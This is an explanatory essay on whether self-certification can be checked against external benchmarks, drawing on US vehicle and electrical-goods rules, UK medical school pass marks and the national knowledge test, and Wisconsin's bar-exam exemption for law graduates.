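# Can an Organisation's Own Certification Be Checked Against an Outside Benchmark?

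## What self-certification is and how it can be checked

Self-certification is an organisation's own formal statement that its product, student or system meets a requirement. Car makers in the United States issue one for every vehicle they sell, and makers of many electrical goods issue one in the European Union. UK medical schools did much the same for their graduates when they set and marked their own final examinations, and companies that build AI models largely decide for themselves when a model is fit for release. Each statement is based on a sign-off, the internal decision that something may be released, licensed or sold.

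Self-certification saves the cost and delay of an outside examination, and the organisation usually knows its own work better than an outside examiner could. But the organisation also benefits from passing. To judge how far to trust the result, people need an external benchmark, which is a common test or standard from outside the organisation that lets them compare its results with those of others.

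### First, second and third parties

Engineers and trade officials call this field conformity assessment, and they take their shared vocabulary from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It classifies assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, a person or organisation assesses itself or something it provides. In a second-party assessment, the assessor is someone with a user's interest in what is being assessed, such as a buyer checking a supplier. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

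A consultant whom a firm hires to run its internal audit still counts as first party if the firm controls the work. Regulators who protect consumers count as second parties because they act for users. Everyday usage is looser and treats any body that tests or audits an organisation as a third-party assessor, provided it is neither that organisation nor its customer. This includes government inspectors.

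ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another body's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An assessor can have one without the other. For example, a laboratory may be independent of a manufacturer but not impartial, because it wants the manufacturer's business next year.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms, because a first party issues a "declaration" and only a third party can issue a "certification". ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a web page for general readers, likewise describes a certificate as written assurance from an independent body. American regulators use the word anyway. *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 outline of the compliance office's work at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces vehicle safety rules, describes the American system as a self-certification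 programme. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the word "certified" on a label who certified the product.

### The four steps of a sign-off

A sign-off has four steps: setting the standard, running the test, judging the result against the standard, and deciding on release. ISO/IEC divides the middle of this sequence into testing, a review of whether the testing was adequate, a decision on whether the thing tested has been shown to meet the requirement, and the issue of a statement. That scheme takes the requirement as given and ends with the statement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing assessment schemes, keeps the same order and adds surveillance, or follow-up checking, at the end.

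An outsider may carry out any of the four steps. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes a "neutrality principle" under which a standard must be usable by a manufacturer, a buyer or an independent body. Nobody can therefore infer who applied a standard from who wrote it. Among physical products, the division of the steps varies widely.

| | Sets the standard | Runs the test | Judges the result | Decides on release |
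|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles, US | Federal government | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Electrical equipment for workplaces, US | Writers of consensus safety standards | Independent laboratory, or a party it has qualified | Independent laboratory | Manufacturer, once the laboratory allows its mark |
| Low-voltage electrical goods, EU | EU law and European standards bodies | Manufacturer, or a laboratory it chooses | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |

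In the United States, *49 USC 30115* requires a manufacturer to certify that each vehicle complies with the federal safety standards. The manufacturer may not issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. The regulator, NHTSA, does not approve vehicles in advance or prescribe the manufacturer's tests. The standards set the required level of performance, and the manufacturer finds its own evidence that a vehicle meets it. NHTSA (2020) restated its long-held position that the test procedures in the standards apply to the agency's own compliance tests, and that a manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if those procedures cannot be run on it.

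For electrical equipment, by contrast, the workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires approval from a laboratory that is independent of manufacturers, vendors and employers. OSHA's notice *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) describes how the laboratory tests a sample or prototype, allows the maker to apply the laboratory's mark, and then typically inspects each factory two to four times a year. OSHA audits the laboratories annually. The notice was a reply to the European Commission, which wanted OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations, as European countries do for the same goods. In those countries, the maker keeps a technical file for at least ten years, and national authorities check products already on the market.

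A university that writes its own final exams, marks them, sets the pass mark and awards the degree controls all four steps of certification. So does any firm that tests its product against a policy it wrote itself.

### What a pass rate leaves open

Organisations that want to show rigour often point to how many candidates they turn away. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose two medical schools, Ash and Birch, each have 200 final-year students. At both, scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 76 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of students score within 10 points of the mean. Ash sets its pass mark at 60, which is 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, and about 5% of its students (11 people) fail. Birch sets its pass mark at 72, which is 0.4 standard deviations below the mean, and about 34% (69 people) fail. Both schools mark honestly and apply their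 own rule strictly, but 58 of the students who pass at Ash would have failed at Birch.

Here the failure rates differ, so an outsider might suspect something. But a third school, Cedar, has weaker students, with a mean of 64 and the same spread, and a pass mark of 48. That mark is also 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, so Cedar fails about 5% of its students, as Ash does. Someone who sees only failure rates cannot tell whether a school has good students or a low pass mark. The problem is harder in practice because schools may not score on the same scale, as this example assumes, and a 76 on one school's paper might be equivalent to a 65 on another's.

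Honest schools can easily set different pass marks. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, treat every pass mark as a product of human judgement, because no statistic can settle how much knowledge is enough. In the most common procedure, the Angoff method, a panel of experts goes through the test question by question, and each member estimates what share of minimally qualified candidates would answer correctly. Each member's estimates add up to a score, and the average of those scores is the pass mark. Panellists who qualified long ago tend to expect too much of a beginner, while others may expect too little because they don't realise how hard candidates prepare. Margolis and colleagues advise programmes with the resources to repeat the exercise with a fresh panel, which shows how much the mark depends on who is on the panel.

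Panels often see the likely pass rate before they finish and may revise their estimates in response. Margolis and colleagues accept this as a check on realism, but warn against moving the pass mark to reach a desired rate. A school that adjusts its mark every year so that 5% fail will report a 5% failure rate however well its students perform, so outsiders can't use that rate to judge whether the students have improved.

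### False passes, false fails and where they come from

A sign-off can be wrong in two ways. A false pass approves something that does not meet the requirement, and a false fail rejects something that does. Margolis and colleagues point out that a false fail harms the rejected candidate, while a false pass harms society. A stricter pass mark reduces false passes but increases false fails. How to balance the two is a policy choice, and a regulator of surgeons may reasonably choose differently from a regulator of hairdressers.

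Poor measurement produces both kinds of error even when nobody acts in bad faith. Suppose Birch's examination typically misses a student's true level by 4 points in either direction (a standard error of 4). A student whose true level is 68, below the pass mark of 72, still has about a 16% chance of passing, and one whose true level is 76 has the same chance of failing. Retakes shift the errors towards undeserved passes. If only luck changes between attempts, the weaker student's chance of passing at least once rises to about 29% with two attempts and 40% with three. Examiners can estimate how many such errors a test makes, but they cannot tell which students near the pass mark were misclassified.

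A standard can also drift over time, which is a different fault. The pass mark may stay at 60 while the questions get easier, or a new panel may expect less of a beginner, and the change then helps or hurts everyone at that organisation. Margolis and colleagues describe an early, large-scale case from the mid-1800s, when some professions loosened their licensing rules, partly because people thought medical and law schools had improved. More schools opened to meet demand, and by the late 1800s few people still believed that graduates of different schools were equivalent.

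Organisations that certify their own students or products may also have an interest in passing them. Training programmes have reasons unrelated to competence, such as tuition income, to keep students, and educators whose reputation rests on their students' results may prefer a lower pass mark. OSHA used the term "self-dealing" for what can happen when a maker certifies its own product. Outsiders have interests too. Experienced practitioners may favour a high pass mark because it keeps competitors out, a complaint that dates back to the medieval guilds. Letting the profession judge can therefore replace a bias towards leniency with a bias towards strictness.

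Measurement error and a tutor's incentive to round up marks need different remedies. A longer test with better questions reduces the error but doesn't change the incentive. An outside examiner doesn't have that incentive but can still write a bad test.

### Ways to check a sign-off

**Common items** are identical test questions that several organisations use to compare results and pass marks. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar all include the same 20 questions. Students at Ash and Birch average about 15 correct, so they are about equally able on that material. Ash's panel expects a borderline student to get 12 right and Birch's expects 14 or 15, so Birch's standard is higher. Cedar's students average 13 and its panel expects about 10, so its results and standard are both lower than Ash's, although the two organisations had looked similar.

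The comparison holds only for the material the questions cover, and only if the schools give the questions under similar conditions. It also cannot show which mark is right, since a dozen schools could agree on one that is too low. Reusing questions year after year is the natural way to detect drift, but Margolis and colleagues note that exposure gives later candidates advance knowledge, so rising scores may reflect leaked questions.

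**A repeat test by an outsider** checks the product itself. NHTSA has run such tests since 1968. Each year its compliance office buys selected vehicles from ordinary dealerships, so that they match what a consumer would get, and contracts independent laboratories to test them. An apparent failure starts an investigation. The manufacturer may examine the vehicle, the instrument calibration and the detailed results, and may question the laboratory staff, because the outsider's test could be wrong. If the evidence holds up and the manufacturer does not announce a recall, the case can go to the agency's lawyers.

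Such a programme finds false passes, but it does not by itself show whether the maker measured badly or ignored a problem. It cannot find false fails, because a design that the maker rejected never goes on sale. The agency also tests only a sample, and NHTSA warns that its laboratory procedures may omit some requirements and may use milder conditions than the standard allows. A result also applies only to the specimen tested. The European Commission told OSHA of a fatal accident with a steam iron that was modified during production after a third party had tested it.

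**Later outcomes**, such as injuries, disciplinary cases or deaths, come closest to measuring what the requirement is for, but they are slow to appear and hard to attribute. In licensing, as Margolis and colleagues note, people who fail also never get a licence, so nobody can observe how they would have practised or use outcomes to identify false fails.

American doctors may practise without specialist certification, so certified doctors can be compared with uncertified ones. Margolis and colleagues cite one study in which certified internists were five times less likely to face disciplinary action, and another in which heart-attack patients of certified doctors had 19% lower mortality. Both results are correlations, and certified doctors may differ from the rest in other ways, including where they work. Lipner, a co-author, works for the board that certifies internists. The findings are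 still some evidence, because they point in the same direction across many specialties.

The most direct test of self-certification would compare the safety of products approved by a third party with that of products declared compliant by their makers. OSHA asked for such data on electrical equipment and found no valid figures that could distinguish the two. It did compare 2005 rates of equipment-related electrical injuries that kept people off work. The rate was 0.46 per 100,000 workers in the United States and 0.87 in the EU, on the reading of the workforce figures most favourable to the EU. But the US and EU counted absences and gathered reports differently, and may also have classified accidents differently. Neither set of figures isolated products that broke the rules. OSHA acknowledged these limits but still treated the gap as a reason for caution.

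OSHA decided to keep its independent laboratories, mainly because the elements of the European system gave it too little assurance. The law also favoured keeping them, because OSHA could switch to manufacturers' declarations only on substantial evidence that they would protect workers to a high degree. Missing data therefore counted against the change, and OSHA's refusal is poor evidence that products sold on a manufacturer's declaration are more dangerous.

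## UK medical schools that passed their own graduates

UK medical schools offer a better-measured case than electrical goods, for which OSHA found no figures comparing makers' own verdicts with an outsider's. From 2013, most of the schools included identical questions in their final exams, but each school still set its own pass mark. Students who graduate in 2024-25 or later must also pass a national knowledge test.

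### Finals before 2024-25

*Assessment at UK medical schools varies substantially in volume, type and intensity* (Devine, Harborne and McManus, 2015) describes how the General Medical Council (GMC), the doctors' regulator, automatically gave a provisional licence to anyone who completed a UK medical degree. New doctors then spent two years in supervised posts. The GMC published the outcomes that graduates had to meet, but each school wrote, ran and marked its own examinations and decided what counted as a pass.

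Schools examined their students in different ways. MacDougall (2015), in *Variation in assessment and standard setting practices across UK undergraduate medicine*, surveyed the 34 schools in January 2014, and 26 described their finals. Of these, 24 used multiple-choice questions and 25 used an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move between timed stations while examiners watch them question a patient, examine one or carry out a procedure. Nine also set short-answer questions. One school gave the OSCE 80% of the weight, and another split the weight equally between the OSCE and multiple-choice questions.

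The amount of testing also varied. Devine and colleagues found that timed written examinations over the whole degree at 25 schools totalled from about 1,000 minutes at Leeds to 3,200 at Cambridge. Shorter tests usually have more measurement error, so two schools with equally demanding pass marks could still differ in how many weak students passed by luck.

External examiners, who are academics from other universities, reviewed each school's assessments, and the GMC inspected the schools, but both reported in words. An external examiner could judge that a school took care over its finals, but had no score to compare with another school's. In *Variability in passing standards for graduation-level knowledge questions across UK Medical Schools* (2017), Taylor, Gurnell and colleagues call the external examiners' evidence entirely qualitative and doubt that it was enough to ensure comparable pass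 marks.

### How a panel arrives at a pass mark

Most schools used the Angoff method to set the pass mark for their multiple-choice finals. MacDougall counted 26 such examinations, of which 17 used Angoff, alone or with another method. Another six used the Ebel method, in which panellists rate each question's relevance as well as its difficulty.

The usual modified form of the Angoff method adds steps to the basic procedure of estimating and averaging. The panel first agrees on a description of the minimally competent candidate, who here knows just enough to start work as a supervised doctor. The panellists then make their estimates alone. On a question with five options, about 20 out of 100 such candidates would guess the right answer, so estimates are seldom lower than that. Afterwards the panellists meet, discuss the questions they disagree on, and may change their estimates. If students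 have answered a question before, the panel may see how many got it right.

Suppose three panellists judge a paper with four questions, and estimate how many out of 100 such candidates would answer each one correctly:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 80 | 65 | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| Panellist B | 90 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Panellist C | 75 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 55 |

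The pass mark is the average of 60, 70 and 55, or about 62%. If B is ill and a colleague who thinks like C steps in, it drops to about 57%, although the questions and the students are the same. On a panel of ten, the same substitution would move the mark by only 1.5 points. But a bigger panel doesn't help if all its members have the same mistaken picture of the minimally competent candidate. That could happen when they all teach at one school, because they mostly meet that school's students.

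### Pass marks for identical questions

The schools share questions through the Medical Schools Council Assessment Alliance. Taylor and colleagues invited all 31 schools with final examinations to join their study, and 22 did so in 2013-14 and 30 in 2014-15. The alliance sent each participating school the same 55 questions in the first year and 60 in the second. Clinicians from several schools had picked these questions to test core knowledge for any new UK doctor. The schools included the questions in their ordinary finals, where they made up about a third of the paper, and set pass marks in their usual way.

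Taylor and colleagues compared the pass marks for these questions at 19 schools in the first year and 26 in the second. They excluded schools that deducted marks for wrong answers or did not set a standard for each question. Few schools used all the questions, so the researchers estimated what each school's pass mark would have been for the full set.

In 2013-14 the most lenient school set a pass mark of 52.0%, and the strictest set one 14.5 percentage points higher. In 2014-15 the lowest pass mark was 48.1% and the gap was 25.0 points. A few extreme schools account for much of this gap. The pass marks of the middle half of schools spanned 5.7 points in the first year and 6.5 in the second (the interquartile range). Even these narrower gaps exceed 4 points, which the schools' own assessment leads had named as the smallest educationally important difference.

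Among the 18 schools with data for both years, those that were relatively strict in one year tended to be relatively strict in the next, with a correlation of 0.57. Chance alone would make two panels differ somewhat, but it would not make the same schools strict in both years. A school's position in the first year accounts for about a third of the variation in the second, so schools could also move a good deal.

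Taylor and colleagues could not explain the differences. Time per question, the point in the course at which students sat the paper, and the choice between Angoff and Ebel had no statistically significant effect. The researchers suggest that panellists may judge by the students they see every day, so that schools with abler students set higher pass marks. Earlier researchers had reported something similar for tests of basic reading and mathematics, but nobody had published evidence of it for medical schools.

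To show how the gaps could affect students, Taylor and colleagues assume that 3% of students score in each 5-point band above the lowest pass mark. On that assumption, in a school of 200 students, 18 who pass under the most lenient mark of 2013-14 would fail under the strictest. For 2014-15, the figure is 30. These are not counts of unfit doctors, because the shared questions were only part of one examination, students had to pass several others, and those who failed could usually resit.

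### Students' scores on identical questions

A lenient pass mark does little damage at a school where almost everyone scores far above it, so students' scores matter too. Hope, Kluth and colleagues (2021), in *Variation in performance on common content items at UK medical schools*, analysed scores from 14,342 sittings at 30 schools in 2016-17 and 2017-18. Schools could again choose which of the 60 shared questions to use, so the fairest comparison is among the 13 schools that all used the same 41 questions in 2016-17, and the 14 that shared 48 the following year. In 2016-17, the top third of the 13 schools averaged 85% and the bottom third 76%, a gap of about one standard deviation.

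Hope and colleagues then worked out what would happen if all 13 schools had the same pass mark. They tried two hypothetical marks rather than any school's real one. A mark of 29.5 out of 41 came closest to failing 5% of students at the four highest-scoring schools, and 24.5 came closest to failing 5% at the four lowest-scoring schools. They chose 5% because it was the typical failure rate on a prescribing test that students across the UK already sat.

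Students at the lowest-scoring school averaged about 30 out of 41, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The strict mark is less than one point below that average, so 39.5% fail. The lenient mark is almost six points below it, and 10.8% fail. In a class of 200, 79 students would fail under the strict mark and 22 under the lenient one, so 57 would pass or fail depending on which mark was used. At the highest-scoring school, 2.6% fail under the strict mark and none fail under the lenient one.

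The schools' actual failure rates were nowhere near 40%. Like Taylor and colleagues, Hope and colleagues suggest that panels may adapt to their local students. Hope and colleagues also suggest that schools may have tested different things in the rest of their papers. Nobody has shown which explanation is right, because Taylor and colleagues compared pass marks without scores, Hope and colleagues compared scores without the schools' real pass marks, and the schools were anonymous in both studies. We also can't tell from the scores which schools had the right standard, since some low-scoring schools may have passed students who knew too little, or some high-scoring schools may have failed students who knew enough.

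### The same graduates a few years later

If a pass meant different things at different schools, graduates should also differ when they next sit a common examination. In *Graduates of different UK medical schools show substantial differences in performance*, McManus, Elder and colleagues (2008) studied 5,827 UK graduates who took the membership examination for hospital physicians between 2003 and 2005. Doctors can sit Part 1, a multiple-choice test, as early as 18 months after they graduate. At the first attempt, 91% of Oxford graduates passed, as did 76% from Cambridge and 67% from Newcastle, compared with 38% from Dundee, 37% from Belfast and 32% from Liverpool. The differences were long-standing, as school averages in 2003 to 2005 correlated at 0.74 with those from 1989 to 1992, or at 0.49 without Oxford and Cambridge.

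Some schools admit stronger students. McManus and colleagues attribute about 60% of the variation between schools to entry grades, and the rest to unmeasured differences in the students or to the teaching. Because only about 30% of UK graduates attempt this examination, the researchers also considered whether some schools' best graduates were choosing other careers. Schools whose graduates did well in this examination also tended to do well in the one for general practitioners. If career choice explained the differences, schools that did badly in this examination should have done well in those for other specialties.

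Devine and colleagues found that schools with more hours of examinations had better results in both of these postgraduate examinations. The correlation across 22 schools was 0.52, and 0.46 after allowing for entry grades. They suggest that frequent testing makes students learn more, and there is good experimental evidence for this elsewhere. But they call their analysis exploratory, and the sample is small.

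A postgraduate examination demands more than a new doctor needs, so all these graduates may have been above any sensible minimum when they left medical school. But the pass rates make it hard to believe that every school's degree certified much the same knowledge. McManus and colleagues thought the pass rates supported a national licensing examination. Several of them held posts with the medical colleges that run the membership examination, although the pass rates leave little room for interpretation.

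### The national Applied Knowledge Test

In June 2021 the GMC approved a plan for the schools to set a shared knowledge test under its regulation. This test and a clinical examination make up the Medical Licensing Assessment, which students graduating in 2024-25 or later must pass.

The Medical Schools Council's *Annual report on the Medical Licensing Assessment Applied Knowledge Test* explains how the knowledge test works. The council, which represents the schools, produces the papers centrally. Each school runs the sitting for its own students, who answer 200 multiple-choice questions over two days. Panels of staff from the schools set the pass mark by the modified Angoff method. An examination board of 11 school representatives and three specialists in test statistics then ratifies the results, with a GMC observer present.

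Between September 2024 and August 2025, 10,437 students at 40 schools sat the test. The pass mark ranged from 115 to 117 out of 200 across sittings. By the end of August, 98.3% of the students had passed and about 180 had not. The council counts each student's most recent attempt, so a student who failed and then passed a resit appears as a pass. Eight schools hold the test a year before graduation, and 1,580 of their students had already sat it in the summer of 2024. Their pass rate was 96.4%, although one school had not yet held its resit.

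Each school used to control its own pass mark. The schools now jointly control a single pass mark, and the GMC decides whether the arrangement meets its requirements.

### Sound judgement or shared habit?

The 98.3% pass rate in the national test may mean that the schools had been judging their students well. Under the strict pass mark that Hope and colleagues modelled, the average school in their comparison would have failed 18% of its students in 2016-17 and 15% in 2017-18, far more than failed the national test. If many schools had been giving degrees to large numbers of students below the profession's agreed minimum, more than 180 of the 10,437 students would probably have failed it.

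This reasoning applies less well to the graduates of 2014, who had prepared for local tests. Students in 2024-25 knew what was coming. They had a full practice paper from the council, and the test followed a content map that the GMC had published, so their results show how people do when they have prepared for this national test.

The pass rate would look much the same if the schools had carried their old standards into the new test. Under the lenient pass mark that Hope and colleagues modelled, the average school would have failed 2.7% of its students in 2016-17 and 1.7% in 2017-18, which is close to the national figure. The match is rough because the questions were different and the national figure includes resits. But the council reports that pass marks and pass rates in its pilots were in line with those traditional at UK medical schools. The panellists work at the schools, and they could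 see how students had done on any question that had already appeared in a pilot or an earlier sitting. People who have seen earlier results are likely to set a standard close to what students already achieve.

The council takes the agreement with past practice as reassurance, but this agreement shows only that the new standard resembles the old ones, not that the old ones were high enough. The Medical Schools Council claims in its press release *Medical schools achieve first national delivery of Medical Licensing Assessment* (2026) that the pass rate reflects the test's high standards, but an easy test would also produce a high pass rate.

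Both explanations may be partly true. The national test fixes the fault that Taylor and colleagues measured, because students at the most lenient school must now reach the same mark as students at the strictest. It is still unclear whether that mark is right, since the people who set it come from the institutions that set the old ones. A panel of hospital supervisors or foreign examiners could help check it by setting a pass mark for the same paper without seeing past results. Researchers could also track how students who only just passed do in their first jobs. Comparing the test with the old finals would not help much, because they differed so widely that the council considers a direct comparison impossible.

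### Results by school

Results for each school would also help. If some schools had been too lenient, their students should now fail more often than others, at least until the teaching catches up. The Medical Schools Council sends each school its own results. In June 2025, the council's *Freedom of Information and the MS AKT* (2025) asked researchers to treat freedom of information requests as a last resort. The council expected many requests to fail under the exemption for information due for publication, because the GMC planned to publish data in 2026. But those data were to be national, so they could not show which schools, if any, had been lenient.

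The questions and answers on the Medical Schools Council's *MLA AKT Board Reports* page describe the differences between schools as small and normal but give no figures for them. A few individual results are public. The University of Liverpool's *Outstanding results in the first national MLA* reports a pass rate of 99.5%, although Liverpool's graduates had the lowest pass rate that McManus and colleagues quoted. Those earlier doctors, however, graduated some twenty years before and took a harder examination. A school with a poor result would also be less likely to announce it. The University of East Anglia's *FOI_25-269 Medicine students required to retake due to failed AKT and OCSE* (2025) reports that one final-year student had to repeat the year in 2024-25, compared with none in 2023-24, four in 2022-23 and three in 2021-22. These numbers are too small to show whether the national test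 changed anything.

The council also argues that nobody should use the results to rank schools. This is reasonable because intakes differ, and with an average of four or five failures per school, one more or one fewer changes the rate noticeably. But checking for leniency doesn't require a ranking. Taylor and colleagues published the spread between schools without naming any of them, as did Hope and colleagues, and the council could do the same.

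### The clinical examination stays local

Every school's clinical assessment must meet the GMC's requirements and draw on the same content map as the knowledge test. But each school designs and runs its own assessment, so students at different schools do not face the same stations or pass mark.

MacDougall describes an earlier comparison in which five schools used the Angoff method to set pass marks for the same six OSCE stations. The marks differed so much that a student could fail at one school with a performance that would have passed at another. A follow-up based pass marks on students whom examiners had judged borderline, and found that this might not remove the problem. Taylor and colleagues cite three studies of this kind and put the gap between the strictest and most lenient schools at around 20 percentage points per station. Hope and colleagues, who cite only the five-school study,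 give a maximum of 13. Each study covered only a few schools, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole country.

The written test cannot make up for this. In McManus and colleagues' data, doctors' marks on the two written parts of the membership examination correlated at 0.60, but their marks on Part 1 and on the clinical part correlated at only 0.25. Some of that drop is an artefact, because only doctors who had passed both written parts could attempt the clinical one. London's graduates are a clearer example, because they were almost exactly average on the written parts but significantly below average on the clinical part. A written test alone would have missed the problem. A student who knows which scan to order may be bad at examining an abdomen or breaking bad news, and whether that student graduates still depends on one school's standard.

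### The objection that no patients came to harm

This variation may not have mattered. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had raised concerns about insufficiently competent graduates from lenient schools. Schools also told the training programme about borderline students, so that those students would get extra support in their first posts. Hope and colleagues add that new doctors seem to settle in well when they have adequate support, so a national examination could be an unnecessary expense.

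McManus and colleagues had already replied to a similar argument from the GMC, which had pointed to the lack of evidence that graduates of different schools differed. They wrote that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That reply applies here too, because tracing harm to lenient schools requires knowing which schools were lenient, and the researchers who measured leniency never knew the schools' names. New doctors also work under supervision, and when a senior colleague catches a mistake before it harms a patient, nobody looks into the school's pass mark.

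Rare outcomes are hard to trace. Suppose that 1% of doctors face a formal sanction within ten years, and that the 30 extra students who pass in Taylor and colleagues' illustration have twice the usual risk. Each year's class at the lenient school would produce 0.3 more sanctioned doctors than expected, or about one for every three classes. Nobody would notice the difference without a large study designed to find it.

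The available evidence on outcomes is indirect. Hope and colleagues cite research in which doctors who did poorly in postgraduate examinations were more likely to face sanctions later, though sanctions are rare. McManus and colleagues cite an American study in which graduates of some medical schools were more likely to face malpractice claims than graduates of others. This is a good reason to look for similar differences in the UK. But the United States has national licensing examinations, so the study gives little reason to expect a national test to remove them.

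## Wisconsin law graduates licensed without a bar examination

The lenient UK medical schools were anonymous, so nobody could trace their graduates' later records. American lawyers are easier to trace. In Wisconsin, public registers show where each lawyer studied, and the courts publish disciplinary decisions. Most Wisconsin lawyers also got their licence without a bar examination, the test that most American law graduates must pass to practise.

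Under Wisconsin's diploma privilege, graduates of the state's two law schools, at the University of Wisconsin and Marquette University, may practise there without a bar examination once their school certifies their legal competence and a state board approves their character. Graduates of other schools must pass Wisconsin's examination or show that they have recently practised elsewhere. Markovic (2022) reports in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* that 32 states had diploma privilege at some point. The American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, came out against it in 1921, and by the end of the 1980s only Wisconsin still had it.

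In the other states, the examination gives law schools an outside benchmark. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes most of it, but each state sets its own pass mark. According to *COVID-19*, a page in the NCBE's magazine The Bar Examiner, the normal pass mark in 2020 was 274 in Oregon and 270 in Washington.

### What the schools certify and the board checks

Under the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *SCR Chapter 40 Admission to the Bar*, the school must have full ABA approval and certify that the graduate has earned at least 84 semester credits. At least 60 of these must come from a list of about 30 legal subjects. At least 30 of the 60 must cover ten compulsory subjects: constitutional law, contracts, criminal law and procedure, evidence, jurisdiction of courts, professional ethics, pleading and practice, real property, torts, and wills and estates.

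The court's rule requires "satisfactory completion" but gives no minimum grade. The University of Wisconsin Law School's *Wisconsin Diploma Privilege Requirements* (2025) set a minimum average of 2.0, which is a C, in the compulsory courses and in those that count towards the 60 credits. The school's own teachers award the grades, so the school both sets and applies the standard students must reach in the subjects the court requires.

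Since October 1995, the Wisconsin Board of Bar Examiners has investigated the character of everyone who applies through the diploma privilege, but the investigation does not test their knowledge of the law. The board must reject applicants who knowingly lie about a material fact, and it cannot approve anyone with a disciplinary case pending. Deans must report anything that reflects badly on an applicant's character.

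Graduates who use the privilege have no examination score to compare with scores from other schools. Marquette Wire, a student newspaper, pointed out that both Wisconsin schools can report a bar passage rate of 100%, because every graduate technically "passes".

Out-of-state graduates have objected to the diploma privilege. In a 2009 appeal, Judge Richard Posner suggested that the privilege would be arbitrary if the two schools taught no more Wisconsin law than Harvard or Yale did. The state later settled the case. The Daily Cardinal's *Diploma privilege challenge defeated* (2010) reports that the Wisconsin Supreme Court then refused a petition to extend the privilege to all law schools or abolish it.

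### Four states that abolished the privilege

Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, studied Mississippi, Montana, South Dakota and West Virginia, which had each exempted the graduates of one law school from the bar examination and began to examine them in the 1980s. He compared public sanctions against graduates of those schools licensed before and after the reform, then subtracted the change over the same period among lawyers in nearby states that had kept their rules. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of region-wide changes, such as stricter discipline. It works only if sanctions in both groups would have followed the same trend without the reform.

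Within ten years of getting a licence, 1.7% of the lawyers who had not needed to pass the examination had received a public sanction, which is not clearly different from the 0.8% to 2.0% of those who had passed it. Within 25 years, the examination requirement had lowered the share sanctioned from 5.1% to 3.9%.

TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021) reprints Rozema's conclusion that the annualised effect is 0.9% and, based on the confidence intervals, no more than 1.6%. These seem to be relative rates, since a fall in the share of lawyers sanctioned from 5.1% to 3.9% is a 24% cut, or just over 0.9% for each of the 25 years. If so, the upper limit is a cut of about 40%, or 20 fewer sanctioned lawyers per 1,000.

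Rozema acknowledges weaknesses in his study. He had no individual records for graduates of the four schools who were never sanctioned, so he used applicant numbers and pass rates to estimate how many got licences after the change. His comparison group included lawyers in large cities, whose work may differ from that of lawyers in four small states. Markovic points out that at about the same time, all four states also adopted a separate national ethics test, the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination, and one tightened its character checks. Rozema's estimate therefore measures the effect of the licensing change and these other changes together.

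The ethics test might explain most of the gap. In another, larger study, Rozema estimated that adopting it lowered misconduct by 20%. A reduction of that size would lower the 5.1% rate to about 4.1%, leaving 0.2 percentage points to be explained by the bar examination and everything else. The estimate may not apply exactly here, and Markovic allows that it could be too high.

Markovic also argues, less convincingly, that an effect of the bar examination should appear soon after lawyers take it, whereas this gap took about two decades to emerge. Few lawyers are sanctioned early in their careers under either system, so a small early difference would be hard to see.

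### Discipline inside Wisconsin

Markovic compared the two routes within Wisconsin, where both groups answer to the same disciplinary authority. Neither group has to take the ethics test, so the test cannot confound the comparison as it did in Rozema's four states.

He reviewed public disciplinary decisions from 2005 to 2019. Lawyers with the diploma privilege made up 62.9% of active lawyers in the state. They accounted for 64.0% of the 542 cases against lawyers practising in Wisconsin and 62.0% of all 666 cases, which include those against lawyers now practising elsewhere. Neither share differs significantly from 62.9%.

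Markovic concludes that the two groups commit misconduct at the same rate, but his data are too imprecise to show this. For the in-state cases, a rough 95% interval for the rate among diploma-privilege lawyers runs from 12% below to 26% above the other group's rate. The true uncertainty is larger because some lawyers appear more than once. Rozema found a sanction rate about 31% higher among diploma-privilege lawyers, which is only just outside that range.

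The two groups also went to different law schools, so good teaching in Wisconsin could hide a benefit of the examination. Markovic checked random samples of 50 lawyers from each group and found that their experience and practice settings were similar, but the samples were too small to detect moderate differences. Wisconsin's pass mark is low, so a stricter examination might have more effect.

From 2015 to 2017, Wisconsin had 7.4 complaints a year per 100 lawyers, almost exactly the state average of 7.3, and its authorities brought disciplinary charges against lawyers about half as often as average. But complaint rates ranged from 4.2 in Delaware to 17.8 in Arizona, and both states use a bar examination. Differences that large probably reflect complaint procedures as well as lawyers' behaviour, and could easily hide a small effect of the licensing rule.

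### Examination scores and later discipline

The best evidence for the bar examination comes from comparing lawyers who all took one. Anderson and Muller (2019) found in California records that lawyers with lower estimated scores were more likely to be disciplined over their careers, and predicted that a lower pass mark would lead to more malpractice and misconduct. They did not have individual scores, so they estimated them from the average admission-test results at each lawyer's law school.

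Markovic describes two smaller studies with similar findings. In Tennessee, lawyers who passed the bar exam on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. In Connecticut, lawyers who had initially failed also had higher discipline rates, but only law school grades and the school's rank had independent effects. The Connecticut researchers suggest that graduates with weaker records more often end up working alone or in small firms, where nobody else can return a client's call.

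Markovic argues that the examination may add little if grades already predict trouble, and cites a New York study in which grades, adjusted for each school's selectivity, correlated at 0.68 with examination scores. That leaves about half of the variation in scores unexplained, although some of it is measurement error. Without an outside test, it would also be hard to know whether a C at one school means the same as a C at another.

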